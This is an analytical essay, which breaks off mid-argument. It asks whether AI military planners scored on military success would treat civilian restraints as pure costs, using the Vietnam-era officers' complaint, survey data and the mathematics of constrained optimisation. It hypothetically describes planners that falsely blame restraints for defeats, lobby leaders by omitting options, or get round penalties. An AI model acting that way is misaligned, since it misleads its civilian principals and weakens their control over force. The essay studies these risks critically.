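# Would AI Military Planners Treat Political Restraints as Costs to Be Removed?

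## The officers' complaint after Vietnam and the AI planners now in use

After the Vietnam War, many American officers argued that civilian leaders had lost it by limiting how the armed forces could fight. President Lyndon Johnson had put targets in North Vietnam off limits, kept ground troops out of Laos and Cambodia, and increased the bombing in steps. The officers pressed later leaders not to send troops to war under such limits. Military staffs have since begun using artificial intelligence to help them plan. If an AI system designed whole campaigns and its developers scored it on military success, would it treat each political limit as an obstacle, blame that limit when a campaign failed, and urge leaders to lift it?

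A planning system has no career, service or dead comrades to think of, as the officers did. If it produced the same complaint, the cause would be the way it is scored or the military writing in its training data. The complaint is also sometimes true. Political limits can seriously harm a campaign, and reporting that harm to leaders is part of a planning system's function, so the complaint alone doesn't prove bias.

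### Limited war and political restraints

In a limited war, a government seeks less than the enemy's complete defeat or deliberately holds back some of the force it could use. In *On Strategy*, a study of Vietnam published by the Army War College in 1981, Colonel Harry Summers counted every American war as limited except the Civil War and the two world wars. In 1898, for example, the United States fought Spain without invading it.

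A *political restraint* is a limit on targets, weapons, places or force levels that civilian leaders set for political reasons and the armed forces could physically exceed. A shortage of ships is therefore not a political restraint, even if it hampers a campaign. Summers (1983), in *Vietnam Lessons*, an essay for general readers, lists the restraints that President Johnson declared at various times: he would bomb only the southern parts of North Vietnam, never invade the North, never use nuclear weapons, and leave alone the Communist bases and supply routes in Laos and Cambodia. Johnson feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea.

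Political restraints usually reach the troops as *rules of engagement*, orders on when, where and against whom they may use force. Commanders also write such rules for other reasons, such as obeying the law or keeping units from firing on each other. The *civilian principal* is the leader who sets the war aims and the restraints, and whom the planner serves. In Vietnam that was Johnson, advised by Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense.

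Military planners and mathematicians use the word "constraint" differently. In Joint Publication 5-0, the American manual on joint planning, a *constraint* is something the command must do and a *restraint* is something it may not do. General Eisenhower was under a constraint in the Second World War because he had to land an army in Europe and could not rely on bombing alone. General MacArthur was under a restraint in Korea because he could not strike Chinese targets north of the Yalu River. In mathematics, a constraint is any condition that a solution has to satisfy, so both generals' orders would count. A *hard constraint*, in the mathematical sense, is a limit that the planner may not break, whatever it would gain.

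Officers and manuals have not always described restraints as interference. Summers opens his first part with a quotation from the Army's 1978 Field Manual 100-1, in which political purpose and military aim together determine the scope of a war, including "restrictions on employment of weapons and choice of targets." On that view, a restraint is part of what the war is for, and an officer who calls it a handicap has already separated the military result from the political one.

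### What the officers said

The complaint took shape before the war ended. Time's *The Army and Viet Nam*, an essay from late 1969, draws on officers who mostly kept their grievances out of public view. They commonly said they had fought "with one hand tied behind their back." In their view, once Johnson decided in 1965 to send combat troops, the forces should have moved fast and in mass, with no restrictions on bombing targets or on pursuing the enemy into sanctuaries across the border. The Pentagon had suggested sending up to 750,000 troops. Many officers believed that air power could have ended the war in about six months if pilots could have hit power plants, transport and military sites all at once. Instead, pilots had to wait for Washington to approve each major new target.

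General William Westmoreland, who commanded in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, told Congress that the war would already have been over, or nearly over, if the United States had kept bombing the North. Every version of the complaint rests on a *counterfactual* like this one, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. In his memoir, *A Soldier Reports* (1976), Westmoreland spread the blame more widely. He wrote, in a passage that Summers quotes, that Johnson "should have forced the Congress to face its constitutional responsibility for waging war." This was a demand for political commitment, which a president could meet without approving any more bombing targets.

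Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, stated the complaint plainly in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978). According to an unsympathetic review in Kirkus Reviews (1978), Sharp had steadily advised the greatest possible use of air power against Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, but the politicians had preferred gradual escalation mixed with negotiation. He took the heavy "Christmas bombing" of December 1972 as proof of what the same tactic would have achieved years earlier. He believed that a country should go all out once it has decided on war.

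In *On Strategy*, Summers makes a different complaint from the one about target lists, and he faults soldiers as well as civilians. He argues that political scientists had explained why the United States should fight and systems analysts had worked out what means it would use, but professional officers had failed to work out how to use those means to achieve the political end. The Army wore itself out against guerrillas whom he considered a secondary force. Johnson chose not to mobilize the public because he feared for his domestic programs, and he never asked Congress to declare war.

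In his 1983 essay, Summers writes that Washington's defensive stance gave the enemy the long-range initiative. He thinks the winning strategy would have been to cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route from North to South, and isolate the southern battlefield. But the trail ran through Laos, where Johnson had forbidden ground operations, so this strategy required the president to lift a restraint. Summers's criticism that the war lacked a strategy is therefore harder to separate from the criticism of political restraints than it seems.

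Time reported signs of a "stab-in-the-back" legend among American officers, like the one German generals spread after 1918, while Summers denied that any had developed. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they concern different culprits. Summers meant the charge that the American people had lost their will, which he found rare in the officer corps. The grievances in Time were mainly against Johnson and McNamara, and Summers also reports that older officers tended to blame civilian leaders while younger ones tended to blame the senior generals.

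### From complaint to rules for the next war

In November 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the civilian Secretary of Defense, gave a speech setting out six tests for sending troops into combat. Vital interests had to be at stake. The government had to commit itself wholeheartedly, with the clear intention of winning, or not send troops at all. It had to define its political and military objectives, keep checking that its forces matched them, and have reasonable assurance of support from Congress and the public. Combat had to be the last resort. Colin Powell, who had been Weinberger's military assistant and became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1989, put more weight on mass and speed. One critic summarized Powell's addition as "the fast, overwhelming and decisive application of maximum force in the minimum time."

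These rules are the best-known statement of the *overwhelming-force tradition*, the view that a country should use force massively and decisively, with few political limits, or not at all. Similar language entered official teaching. The *Joint Doctrine Capstone and Keystone Primer* states that the use of military capability in conflict "must be decisive and overwhelming." The rules also moved the argument over limits to before a war begins. Sharp had complained about limits inside a war already under way. An adviser who follows Weinberger's second test never has to ask a president to lift such limits, because he advises against starting any war that would require them.

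*Prophets or Praetorians?*, a 2003 article by Robert Cassidy, then a serving Army major, criticizes the officers' complaint and traces it back to Emory Upton, a nineteenth-century officer who blamed the defects of the American military system on too much civilian control. Cassidy used the term "Uptonian paradox" for the Army's reverence for Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, while keeping its distance from his main theme, the link between force and political purpose. In his view, the modern military tends to separate military from political matters once a war begins and to prescribe its preferred kind of war to its civilian leaders. He argued that the Weinberger and Powell rules amount to a ban on anything but conventional war, and he was writing while the Army faced guerrillas in Afghanistan and Iraq. He was equally critical of the Army's embrace of a book sponsored by the War College,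 apparently *On Strategy*, which argued that the military had not fought conventionally enough in Vietnam.

Cassidy's criticism is strong against the all-or-nothing test. A president may have good reason to want a small, tightly limited operation, and a rule that treats limits as a sign of weak commitment makes it hard for advisers to plan one well. His criticism is weaker against the tests on objectives and public support, which require civilian leaders to decide more and to state their decisions more clearly. It also matters that Weinberger, a civilian member of the cabinet, announced the rules, and that officers did not impose them on an unwilling government.

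### What the generals told Kinnard

The complaint is famous, but it is harder to establish how many officers held it. The best figures come from Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army brigadier general who had become a political scientist. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. About 110 of them (64 percent) replied. Kinnard published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*, and Frank Jones (2026) of the Army War College reviews them.

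The generals were critical of Washington. Sixty-eight percent said that the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been, or "rather fuzzy." Asked whether the war had been worth it, given the casualties and the turmoil at home, 14 percent said yes, and another 25 percent said yes but that the effort should have been greater. A further 25 percent thought that the United States should have stopped at advising the South Vietnamese, 28 percent said that the war had not been worth it, and 8 percent gave no answer. So a majority of all respondents, 53 percent, thought that the country should have done less or that the war had not been worth it.

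The complaint about restraints appears most clearly, if at all, among the 25 percent who wanted a greater effort. Even that answer is ambiguous, because "greater" could mean more troops, a call-up of the reserves, a declaration of war or freer bombing. Jones reports no question about whether political limits had caused the failure. A general who calls the objectives fuzzy is blaming Washington for being vague, not for restricting how he could fight.

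The generals also found plenty wrong with the military's own conduct of the war, so they are unlikely to have blamed the defeat entirely on politicians. Fifty-eight percent thought that "search and destroy," the Army's main tactic, had been unsound from the start or had become so. Sixty-one percent said that units had often inflated their counts of enemy dead, and 55 percent called the kill ratio a misleading measure of progress.

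On the other hand, Kinnard surveyed only Army generals, most of whom had commanded ground combat formations. Johnson's limits on bombing mainly affected the Air Force and the Navy, and Sharp was an admiral. The survey may well understate the complaint in the services where it was strongest. The generals also answered before the war ended. In 1974, 57 percent of them rated the South Vietnamese army adequate and gave it better than even odds of holding, but it collapsed the next year. Still, the figures rule out the idea that senior Army officers as a body blamed the defeat on restraints alone.

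### Reporting a cost, blaming a restraint, lobbying to lift it

People who argue about the officers' complaint tend to confuse three things an adviser can do about a restraint. The ban on ground operations in Laos is a convenient example of such a restraint.

*Reporting* means telling the principal how the restraint hinders the military effort. A staff officer might write that the ban leaves the Ho Chi Minh Trail open to the enemy, estimate the amount of supplies that comes down it each month, and say how sure he is of that estimate. Civilian leaders need this information, and an adviser who softened it to please them would be failing at his job.

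*Blaming* means naming the restraint as the cause of a failure. The adviser now claims that the campaign would have succeeded without the ban, and this counterfactual is much harder to support than a tonnage estimate. He may be right, but if the campaign would have failed anyway, his claim is *false blame*. An adviser can report a restraint's harm accurately and still blame it falsely, since a restraint can do a campaign serious harm without deciding its outcome.

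*Lobbying* is advice shaped to change the principal's decision on the restraint rather than inform it. An adviser who openly recommends lifting the ban, and sets out the risk of Chinese intervention alongside the gain, is still informing the decision. The advice becomes lobbying when the adviser leaves out the best plan that respects the ban, plays down the risk, or makes it harder for the principal to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because the principal cannot easily see what an adviser has left out.

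All three appear in Summers's 1983 essay. He reports what Johnson forbade, blames the resulting defensive posture for much of the failure, and suggests that the Joint Chiefs might have forced the president to adopt a winning strategy by quietly threatening to resign in early 1965. Such a threat would give the president no new information about Laos, but it would make it harder for him to refuse. The Chiefs never made that threat, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited War, Joint Chiefs of Staff and*, they kept urging more troops and heavier bombing despite evidence that neither was bringing North Vietnam to accept American aims.

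### AI in planning staffs in 2026

An *AI strategic planner* is an AI system that proposes, compares or revises whole campaigns, rather than picking single targets. Some of the newest military tools are for targeting. Tucker (2026) reported on one in June, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. "Agentic" software carries out a chain of steps without a person prompting each one.

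Campaign planners also use language models, and the fullest first-hand account is *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026). Christopher Denzel is a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, a headquarters that handles military readiness, the alliance with Tokyo and much diplomacy. His team worked mostly on classified networks with the Maven Smart System, a military software platform that gave them access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. They also tried Ask Sage, a service that offers several companies' models. They used the models to digest guidance, draft text and generate rival ways of framing the command's campaign. Each framing was tidy and defensible, but each failed at some point, usually because it subordinated one of the command's roles to another. The planners finally recommended that the commander accept three separate roles and stop looking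 for a single scheme.

Denzel's main worry is that language models produce balanced plans that weight objectives evenly and hide the choices a commander has to make. This is close to the opposite of the overwhelming-force tradition, in which one aim overrides the rest. But it is weak evidence that planners built on such models would not repeat the officers' complaint, because Denzel describes peacetime planning, with no failing campaign to explain. He also insists that no algorithm can settle which objective should prevail, because priorities are set by someone with authority and cannot be found in the data. That argument also applies to deciding whether a political restraint should outweigh a military gain.

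*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 war game at the Army War College in which a team of staff officers asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for the limits on available resources. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Resource limits differ from political restraints, but a planner that overlooks one may overlook the other, and the officers' deference would matter in either case.

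In another exercise that month, on a Chinese cyberattack, Army strategists in training ended with a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf mention this only in passing, and they call their evidence anecdotal. They judge language models unfit for autonomous staff work because the ones they tried could not calculate reliably, reason about geography or keep track of long tasks. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, so newer models may not have all these failings. The deference comes from the people using the models, and better models could easily make it worse.

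By the definition above, Denzel's team already had a modest version of an AI strategic planner, because its models proposed and compared framings for a whole campaign. But these were general-purpose language models, and neither account describes a system that its developers had trained or scored on winning campaigns. Their output also went to staff officers and a military commander, several levels below any civilian who could lift a restraint. It may reach those civilians more easily than the chain of command suggests. Denzel has watched staffs proceed as if a model's coherent recommendation could replace a decision, and staffs can pass a recommendation upward without anyone having decided on it.

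## Why a restraint looks like a pure cost to a planner scored on military success

A dedicated campaign planner would need a score, a number that rises as plans improve, so that it could compare plans or learn from simulated ones. Published prototypes for lower levels of command show what these scores tend to contain.

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the U.S. Army Cyber Institute that trains a simulated squad of about ten soldiers by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and comes to favor those that earn reward. The squad earns 5 points for destroying an enemy squad in a mock village and loses 5 if the enemy destroys it. Each enemy death adds 0.45, each friendly death subtracts 0.50, and small amounts depend on distance from the enemy and on collisions. The scoring doesn't include civilians or political limits, which is reasonable for a squad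 drill.

The results show that such software follows its score literally. In three of the five training setups, the squad had no kills and no losses, yet it averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points. It probably earned most of those points by approaching the enemy, since each decision that brought it closer earned 0.002 points, or up to 10 over a full run of 5,000 decisions. Corbett's own explanation is that training settled too early on inferior routes.

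Systems designed to plan for larger forces use similar scores. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) compares plans in 50 synthetic scenarios by the friendly side's advantage over the enemy, its win rate in simulated war games and a rubric for agreement with Army doctrine. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a South Korean system that would weigh each plan's probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and select the plan most likely to succeed. The paper uses a river as its example of a "constraint". It lists hospitals and heritage sites among the things a planner should take into account, but leaves out strategy entirely because it involves diplomacy and politics.

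That exclusion makes sense for a division or a corps, since someone higher up has already settled the politics. It would become a problem if developers used the same kind of score for whole campaigns, where political restraints determine much of what the forces may do.

### A worked example

Suppose that a planner has a single choice to make, the intensity of strikes, *x*, which runs from 0 (none) to 10 (everything available). All the numbers here are invented. Military success is

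M(x) = 0.10x − 0.005x².

The first strikes hit the most valuable targets, so each further unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and the added gain falls to zero at 10.

The principal also cares about escalation, such as the risk that a neighboring power enters the war. Escalation harm is 0.0075x², which is small at first and then grows quickly. Subtracting it from military success gives the principal's value:

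V(x) = 0.10x − 0.0125x².

This is highest at x = 4, where its slope, 0.10 − 0.025x, equals zero. The principal therefore forbids any intensity above 4.

If the planner is scored on M alone, the best it can reach under the limit is M(4) = 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Without the limit, it would choose 10 and reach M(10) = 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. The restraint therefore reduces military success by 0.18, more than a third of what was possible without it.

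Lifting the limit would raise the planner's score by 0.18 but lower the principal's value by 0.45, from V(4) = 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 to V(10) = 1.00 − 1.25 = −0.25. The principal would do better by ordering no strikes, which is worth zero, than by letting the planner carry out its best plan. The planner's arithmetic is correct, but its score has no term for what the limit protects.

### The shadow price of a limit

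The *shadow price* of a limit is the rate at which the best attainable score rises as the limit is loosened. If M*(b) is the highest M that a planner can reach when x ≤ b, the shadow price is the slope of M*(b). In the example, the planner goes right up to any limit below 10, so M*(b) equals M(b) and the shadow price is the slope of M, which is 0.10 − 0.01b. At b = 4 it is 0.06.

A shadow price is never negative. If the principal raises the limit from b to some higher b′, every plan that the old limit allowed is still available, along with some new ones. The planner can keep its old plan, so M*(b′) is at least as large as M*(b). This is true whatever the shape of M. It is also true for restraints that aren't a single number, because taking a target off a forbidden list or opening a border to ground troops also adds plans without removing any. If the best plan already lies inside the limit,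 loosening the limit changes nothing and the shadow price is zero.

So if a planner's score leaves out what a restraint protects, the planner can find that the restraint lowers the score or makes no difference, but never that it raises it. The planner doesn't need a preference for force to reach this result. A delivery company's routing software, scored on parcels per hour, would rate a speed limit the same way, because its score leaves out pedestrians' safety. Even a restraint that helps the military effort would make no difference to the score at best, since a planner that had modeled the help would have stayed within the limit anyway. The proof assumes that M stays the same when the limit moves. That assumption would fail if, for example, the declared limit kept another country out of the war.

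The shadow price also holds only for small changes. An online text on linear programming, *marginal values*, gives factory planners the same warning about the price of raw materials. In the strike example, a staff officer who multiplied 0.06 by the six units between 4 and 10 would report that the restraint lowers the score by 0.36. It actually lowers the score by 0.18, because the later strikes achieve less.

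### Hard constraints, penalties and shared goals

Developers have three main ways to write a restraint into a planner. They can forbid the planner from crossing it, subtract points for crossing it, or make what the restraint protects part of the goal. The table shows the plan each method produces in the strike example.

| How developers write the restraint | Intensity chosen | Military success (M) | Principal's value (V) |
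|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Hard constraint, x ≤ 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Penalty of 0.03 per unit above 4 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Penalty of 0.06 or more per unit above 4 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Shared goal, escalation harm estimated correctly | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Shared goal, escalation harm estimated at a third of its true size | 6.7 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

With a **hard constraint**, the planner looks for the highest score among the permitted plans only. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning usually state the problem as in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026): find the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected reward J(π) while keeping an expected cost C(π) at or below a limit d. A common method is to maximize

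J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a weight that training adjusts. It goes up while the policy exceeds the limit and comes down when the policy is within it. An earlier method, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), likewise raises λ slowly until the policy complies. In well-behaved problems λ settles at the shadow price, so training a planner to obey a restraint also yields an estimate of what the restraint costs on its score.

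Calling these limits "hard" can overstate what the methods guarantee. The limit d applies to an average, so a policy that makes two forbidden strikes in one simulated war and none in the next satisfies a limit of one. For a target that leaders have ruled out completely, developers would have to set d to zero or, better, remove the target from the planner's choices. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend building a requirement into the available choices wherever the problem allows it. They also warn that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Even a limit that is never broken restricts only the actions it counts. If it counts only air strikes, a planner that is scored on M and also controls artillery will shift effort to artillery, which may be just as likely to widen the war.

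More important for the officers' complaint, a hard constraint changes the plan but not the scoring. The planner stays at 4, but the shadow price is still 0.06, so any comparison of plans it produces will still show the restraint as a loss.

A **penalty** makes the planner weigh the restraint against military gain. If the penalty is 0.03 points for each unit above 4, the planner goes to 7, because the three extra units add 0.135 points of military value and lose only 0.09 to the penalty. The planner stops at 4 only if the penalty is at least 0.06, the shadow price. But developers rarely know the shadow price beforehand, and it changes. If events doubled the military value of every strike, the shadow price at 4 would double to 0.12, and a penalty of 0.06 would let the planner go to 7. A penalty is therefore most likely to fail when crossing the limit brings the largest military gain, and leaders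 may well have imposed the restraint with that temptation in mind.

How well a penalty enforces the original limit also depends on its form. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, generally match the limit exactly only if the coefficient is infinite. In the strike example, a squared penalty has no slope at the limit, while military success is still rising there at 0.06 per unit, so the planner always goes at least slightly over. Penalties that start abruptly can work with finite coefficients, but only under further conditions. Very large coefficients can make training unstable and the resulting behavior too cautious. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), which covers industrial processes, also warns that good coefficients are hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee strict compliance.

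Experiments show that a fixed penalty can be hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a simulated robot with a penalty coefficient of 1 earned its reward but far exceeded the limit, while with a coefficient of 5 it committed few violations but never learned to earn any reward. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 coefficients on a small classification task in which the model's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None hit the target, and the closest one that met the requirement gave 74 percent accuracy. The Lagrange method hit the target with 15 of 20 settings and reached 84 percent accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked.

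For some problems, no coefficient gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues criticize a common shortcut that charges for the whole restricted quantity rather than only the excess over the limit. The shortcut works in the strike example, where a charge of 0.06 on every unit of intensity leads the planner to 4. But suppose each added unit of force contributed more to military success than the last, as the overwhelming-force tradition holds, with M = 0.005x². Then any charge below 0.05 per unit leads the planner to 10, and any charge above it leads to 0. The planner would recommend all-out force or none, as the tradition itself does, and no charge would produce a limited campaign.

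*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another case. A software agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as possible at a point between them. If developers give the three places different weights, the highest-scoring pattern leaves some place with too little time. If the weights are equal, every pattern scores the same, so the agent has no reason to pick the right one. An order to cover two allies' borders at once poses the same problem. The paper's solution keeps adjusting the multipliers, which are the weights on the limits, while the agent operates and includes their current values in the agent's input. A campaign planner built this way would receive the current weight on each limit whenever it chose a move.

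The best argument against using penalties for political restraints is that they can let an engineer decide how much battlefield gain justifies breaking a president's order. A limit of 4 is a public commitment that anyone can check against the plan. Cutting a penalty coefficient from 0.06 to 0.03 relaxes the limit just as surely, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit real preferences, and a penalty may be enough for a leader who wants the forces to spare bridges where they can.

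With a **shared goal**, the score includes escalation harm, so the planner maximizes V. It then chooses 4 even without a limit, so a limit of 4 has a shadow price of zero. If the principal had set the limit too low, at 3, the shadow price would be 0.025, and this time it would correctly indicate that loosening the limit served the principal's aims. Unlike a planner scored on M, this planner can tell a well-judged restraint from a mistaken one.

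All of this depends on estimating the harm correctly. If developers enter a third of the true harm, the planner prefers an intensity of 6.7 and the principal's value falls to 0.11. The planner would also report that the limit of 4 is too tight, with a shadow price of 0.04, and the report would look complete because it appeared to include escalation. Real escalation may also be harder to model than a smooth curve. For instance, the harm from the Chinese intervention that Johnson feared might have been close to zero up to some unknown level of bombing and enormous beyond it. Developers may therefore want to keep the hard limit even in a planner with a shared goal.

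### Do leaders need the shadow price?

One good defense of a planner scored on M is that the shadow price gives leaders information they need. A principal who looked only at escalation harm would forbid all strikes, because harm is lowest at zero intensity. To set the limit well, the principal has to find the point where one more unit of intensity adds as much harm as military success. At x = 4, the slope of military success is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, and the slope of escalation harm is 0.015 × 4 = 0.06. The shadow price is the first of these slopes, and the military staff is the natural source for it.

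The reply is sound if the planner labels the price as a partial figure. Textbooks usually define a shadow price as the most that one should pay for an extra unit of a resource. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price*, a note written for managers, warns that this definition can lead to wrong decisions and instead defines the price as the most that the costs left out of the calculation may amount to. For the strikes, a price of 0.06 means that the principal should loosen the limit only if the escalation harm from further strikes is below 0.06 per unit. That harm has already reached 0.06 at 4 and rises from there, so the limit should stay.

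Two reports can therefore give the same number and lead to different decisions. If the planner reports that "the limit is costing us 0.06 per unit," the principal may read that figure as a net loss. The planner could instead report that "loosening the limit would add about 0.06 per unit to military success, before counting escalation," which makes clear that the estimate is incomplete. An honest planner would also state the range over which the estimate applies, since the gain shrinks as intensity rises.

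A label cannot correct a bad model of the war, however. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists forecasts of a plan's chance of success among the proposed uses of military AI. It also cites research finding that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. A restraint's shadow price can never be negative, so it is certain before the planner runs that it will report either some military cost or none. The run adds only the size of that cost, which is what an unvalidated model is least able to estimate.

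Even a planner with a narrow score could produce a related kind of information that leaders would want. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing during training often means that no solution can satisfy its constraint. If developers entered both the war aims and the restraints as constraints, such growth could be a sign that the forces cannot achieve the aims within the limits. Leaders might then lower the aims instead of lifting the limits. Labeling the multiplier accurately also doesn't stop a planner from acting on it, for instance by pressing for a higher limit.

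### Why political value is hard to put into the score

Developers might help a planner recognize useful restraints by giving it the same goal as its leaders, V. But somebody has to write V down, and leaders seldom say what it is.

Johnson's list of forbidden targets didn't specify how much added risk of war with China was acceptable in order to stop a month's supplies on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Leaders can have good reasons to keep such a figure secret. An enemy who learned how much escalation a president would tolerate could exploit it, and allies or voters might reject an explicit tradeoff that they could accept if it were left vague. Most of the generals Kinnard surveyed thought even the war's objectives were unclear, and a scoring formula has to be much more precise than an objective.

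Leaders and factions within a government also disagree over war aims, terms of negotiation and legitimate targets. A developer who fixed one set of weights would be taking a side, perhaps without noticing. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on military automation, observes that machine learning works best on tasks with clear goals and measures, while goals in war are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving." The article adds that military organizations tend to fall back on measuring their own performance. That habit would push a planner's score toward M, because sorties and destroyed targets are easier to count than a neighbor's restraint.

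The article separates prediction from judgment, or ranking outcomes, and compares the two to forecasting rain and deciding whether to carry an umbrella. It was written when ChatGPT was new, and some of its doubts about what AI can predict are now outdated. But better prediction doesn't remove the problem of judgment. A planner might forecast the chance of Chinese intervention perfectly and still have no authority to decide what chance is acceptable, as Denzel argued about priorities in general.

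Even a correct V can go out of date. Suppose the neighboring power privately promises to stay out, and escalation harm falls by half. The principal's best intensity rises from 4 to about 5.7, but a planner still using the old weights will keep to a limit that is now too low. If the danger grows instead, the same planner will recommend too much force.

Developers could try to have the planner treat the limit as evidence of what the leader values. If the leader chose 4 knowing what strikes achieve, then escalation harm at 4 must be rising by about 0.06 per unit. This inference would at least stop the planner from rating every restraint as a pure loss. But one limit shows only how fast harm rises at that point, not how it behaves elsewhere. The method also assumes that the leader set the limit correctly, so a planner that relied on it alone could never discover that a restraint was too tight.

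## Deciding whether a restraint caused a failure

A planner scored on military success counts most restraints as losses before a campaign begins. If the campaign then fails, the staff will ask the planner why, and the answer depends on how the campaign would have gone without the restraints, which no one can observe.

### How a planner would explain a defeat

To explain a defeat, the planner needs a list of possible causes and a model of the war. It changes only one cause in the model, reruns the campaign and checks whether the campaign now succeeds. Then it restores that cause and changes the next.

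For Vietnam, the list would include Johnson's limits on bombing and his ban on ground operations in Laos. It would also include the search-and-destroy tactics that most of Kinnard's generals criticized, the weakness of the South Vietnamese government, and the faulty strategy that Summers blamed.

Suppose the strike campaign from the earlier example keeps to its limit of 4 and ends with a military success of 0.24, below the 0.35 it needed. The planner reruns the campaign, changing one thing at a time. The results below are invented.

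| One change to the model | Military success | Reaches 0.35? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | No |
| No limit on strikes (intensity 10) | 0.375 | Yes |
| Better information about targets | 0.36 | Yes |
| No foreign supplies for the enemy | 0.33 | No |
| Earlier training for the allied army | 0.30 | No |

If the model is right, the restraint was a cause of the failure, because the campaign would have succeeded without it. Poor information about targets was a cause in the same sense, because better intelligence would also have been enough. A report that named only the restraint would be accurate but incomplete, and leaders who read it might lift a limit they had good reason to keep.

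Suppose the campaign had needed 0.40. Lifting the limit would still have added 0.135, but the campaign would have failed anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the restraint for the failure. Testing changes one at a time can also miss a remedy. Neither of the last two changes reaches 0.35 alone, but together they reach 0.39 if their effects simply add up.

The choice of which possible causes to test matters as much as the arithmetic. A restraint is often a single line in the planner's instructions, so the planner can delete it and rerun the simulated war in moments. The South Vietnamese government's lack of legitimacy is harder to test because nobody knows what deletion would correct it. A planner that tests only what it can easily change will therefore conclude that the restraint caused the failure more often than the facts justify.

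A planner that rates its own operations highly has another reason to look elsewhere for the cause of a failure. Summers opens his book with the puzzle that the Army, in his view, succeeded in everything it set out to do in tactics and logistics, yet North Vietnam won. If a planner considered only its own battles and the limits on them as possible causes, and the battles had gone well, it would blame the limits.

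### Harm that the model leaves out

In the earlier example, each added strike achieved less than the one before, but none damaged the military effort. In a war against insurgents, strikes can damage it. A strike that kills civilians may help the enemy recruit and make informants stop helping the forces.

*The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2017) compares the number of tips that Iraqis gave to coalition and government forces each week, from June 2007 to June 2008, with records of civilian deaths. For every two civilians that coalition forces killed, about two fewer tips arrived the following week, and for every two that insurgents killed, about one more arrived. Heavy fighting that both killed civilians and kept people from calling would not explain the rise after insurgent killings. Tips led troops to weapons caches and bomb factories, so losing them is a military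 loss that a model counting only destroyed targets would leave out.

Suppose that backlash of this kind subtracts 0.005x² from military success in the strike example. The true curve is then

T(x) = 0.10x − 0.01x².

At an intensity of 4, success is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24, which matches the result of the failed campaign. Success peaks at 0.25, at an intensity of 5, and falls to zero at 10. It doesn't reach 0.35 at any intensity, so the campaign would have failed with or without the limit.

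The planner's original model had no backlash and predicted 0.32 at an intensity of 4. Its developers can see that the result was worse than predicted, but they may repair the model in the wrong place. If they assume that every strike was simply a quarter less effective than planned, the new curve is

F(x) = 0.75(0.10x − 0.005x²).

This curve also gives 0.24 at 4, so it fits the failed campaign exactly. At 10 it gives 0.375, the figure in the table that made the restraint look like a cause. Both repairs explain the failure, but one implies that the forces needed many more strikes, while the other implies that more strikes would have ruined the campaign.

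### No evidence from beyond the limit

More data from the same campaign would do little to settle which repair is right. Between intensities of 0 and 4, the two curves never differ by more than 0.025. If each measurement of success has an error of about 0.10, the staff would need about 64 separate measurements at an intensity of 2 before a gap of that size was twice its standard error. At 10 the curves differ by 0.375, so a few measurements would be enough, but the forces never went to 10 because of the limit.

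So the better the forces keep a restraint, the less anyone learns about what breaking it would do. The planner will still give a figure for an intensity of 10 if the staff ask, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve its developers chose, and little in the record of the war can be used to check it.

People who defend a restraint also lack evidence about what would have happened without it. A president who claims that one more step would have brought China into the war has no data from beyond the limit. This lack of evidence is a reason for the planner to give a much wider range of uncertainty for forbidden plans than for permitted ones, but it is not a reason to call the restraint wise.

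### The best of several untried options

A planner usually devises several alternatives to the current plan and reports the best of them. Suppose it devises five campaigns that the restraint forbids, each exactly as good as the current one. The planner's estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the planner will pick the campaign with the highest estimate.

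The largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.163, so the best-looking campaign will appear better than the current one by about 1.163 × 0.10 = 0.116 on average, even though none of the five is better. If the staff know the current campaign's value exactly, at least one of the five will look like an improvement 31 times out of 32.

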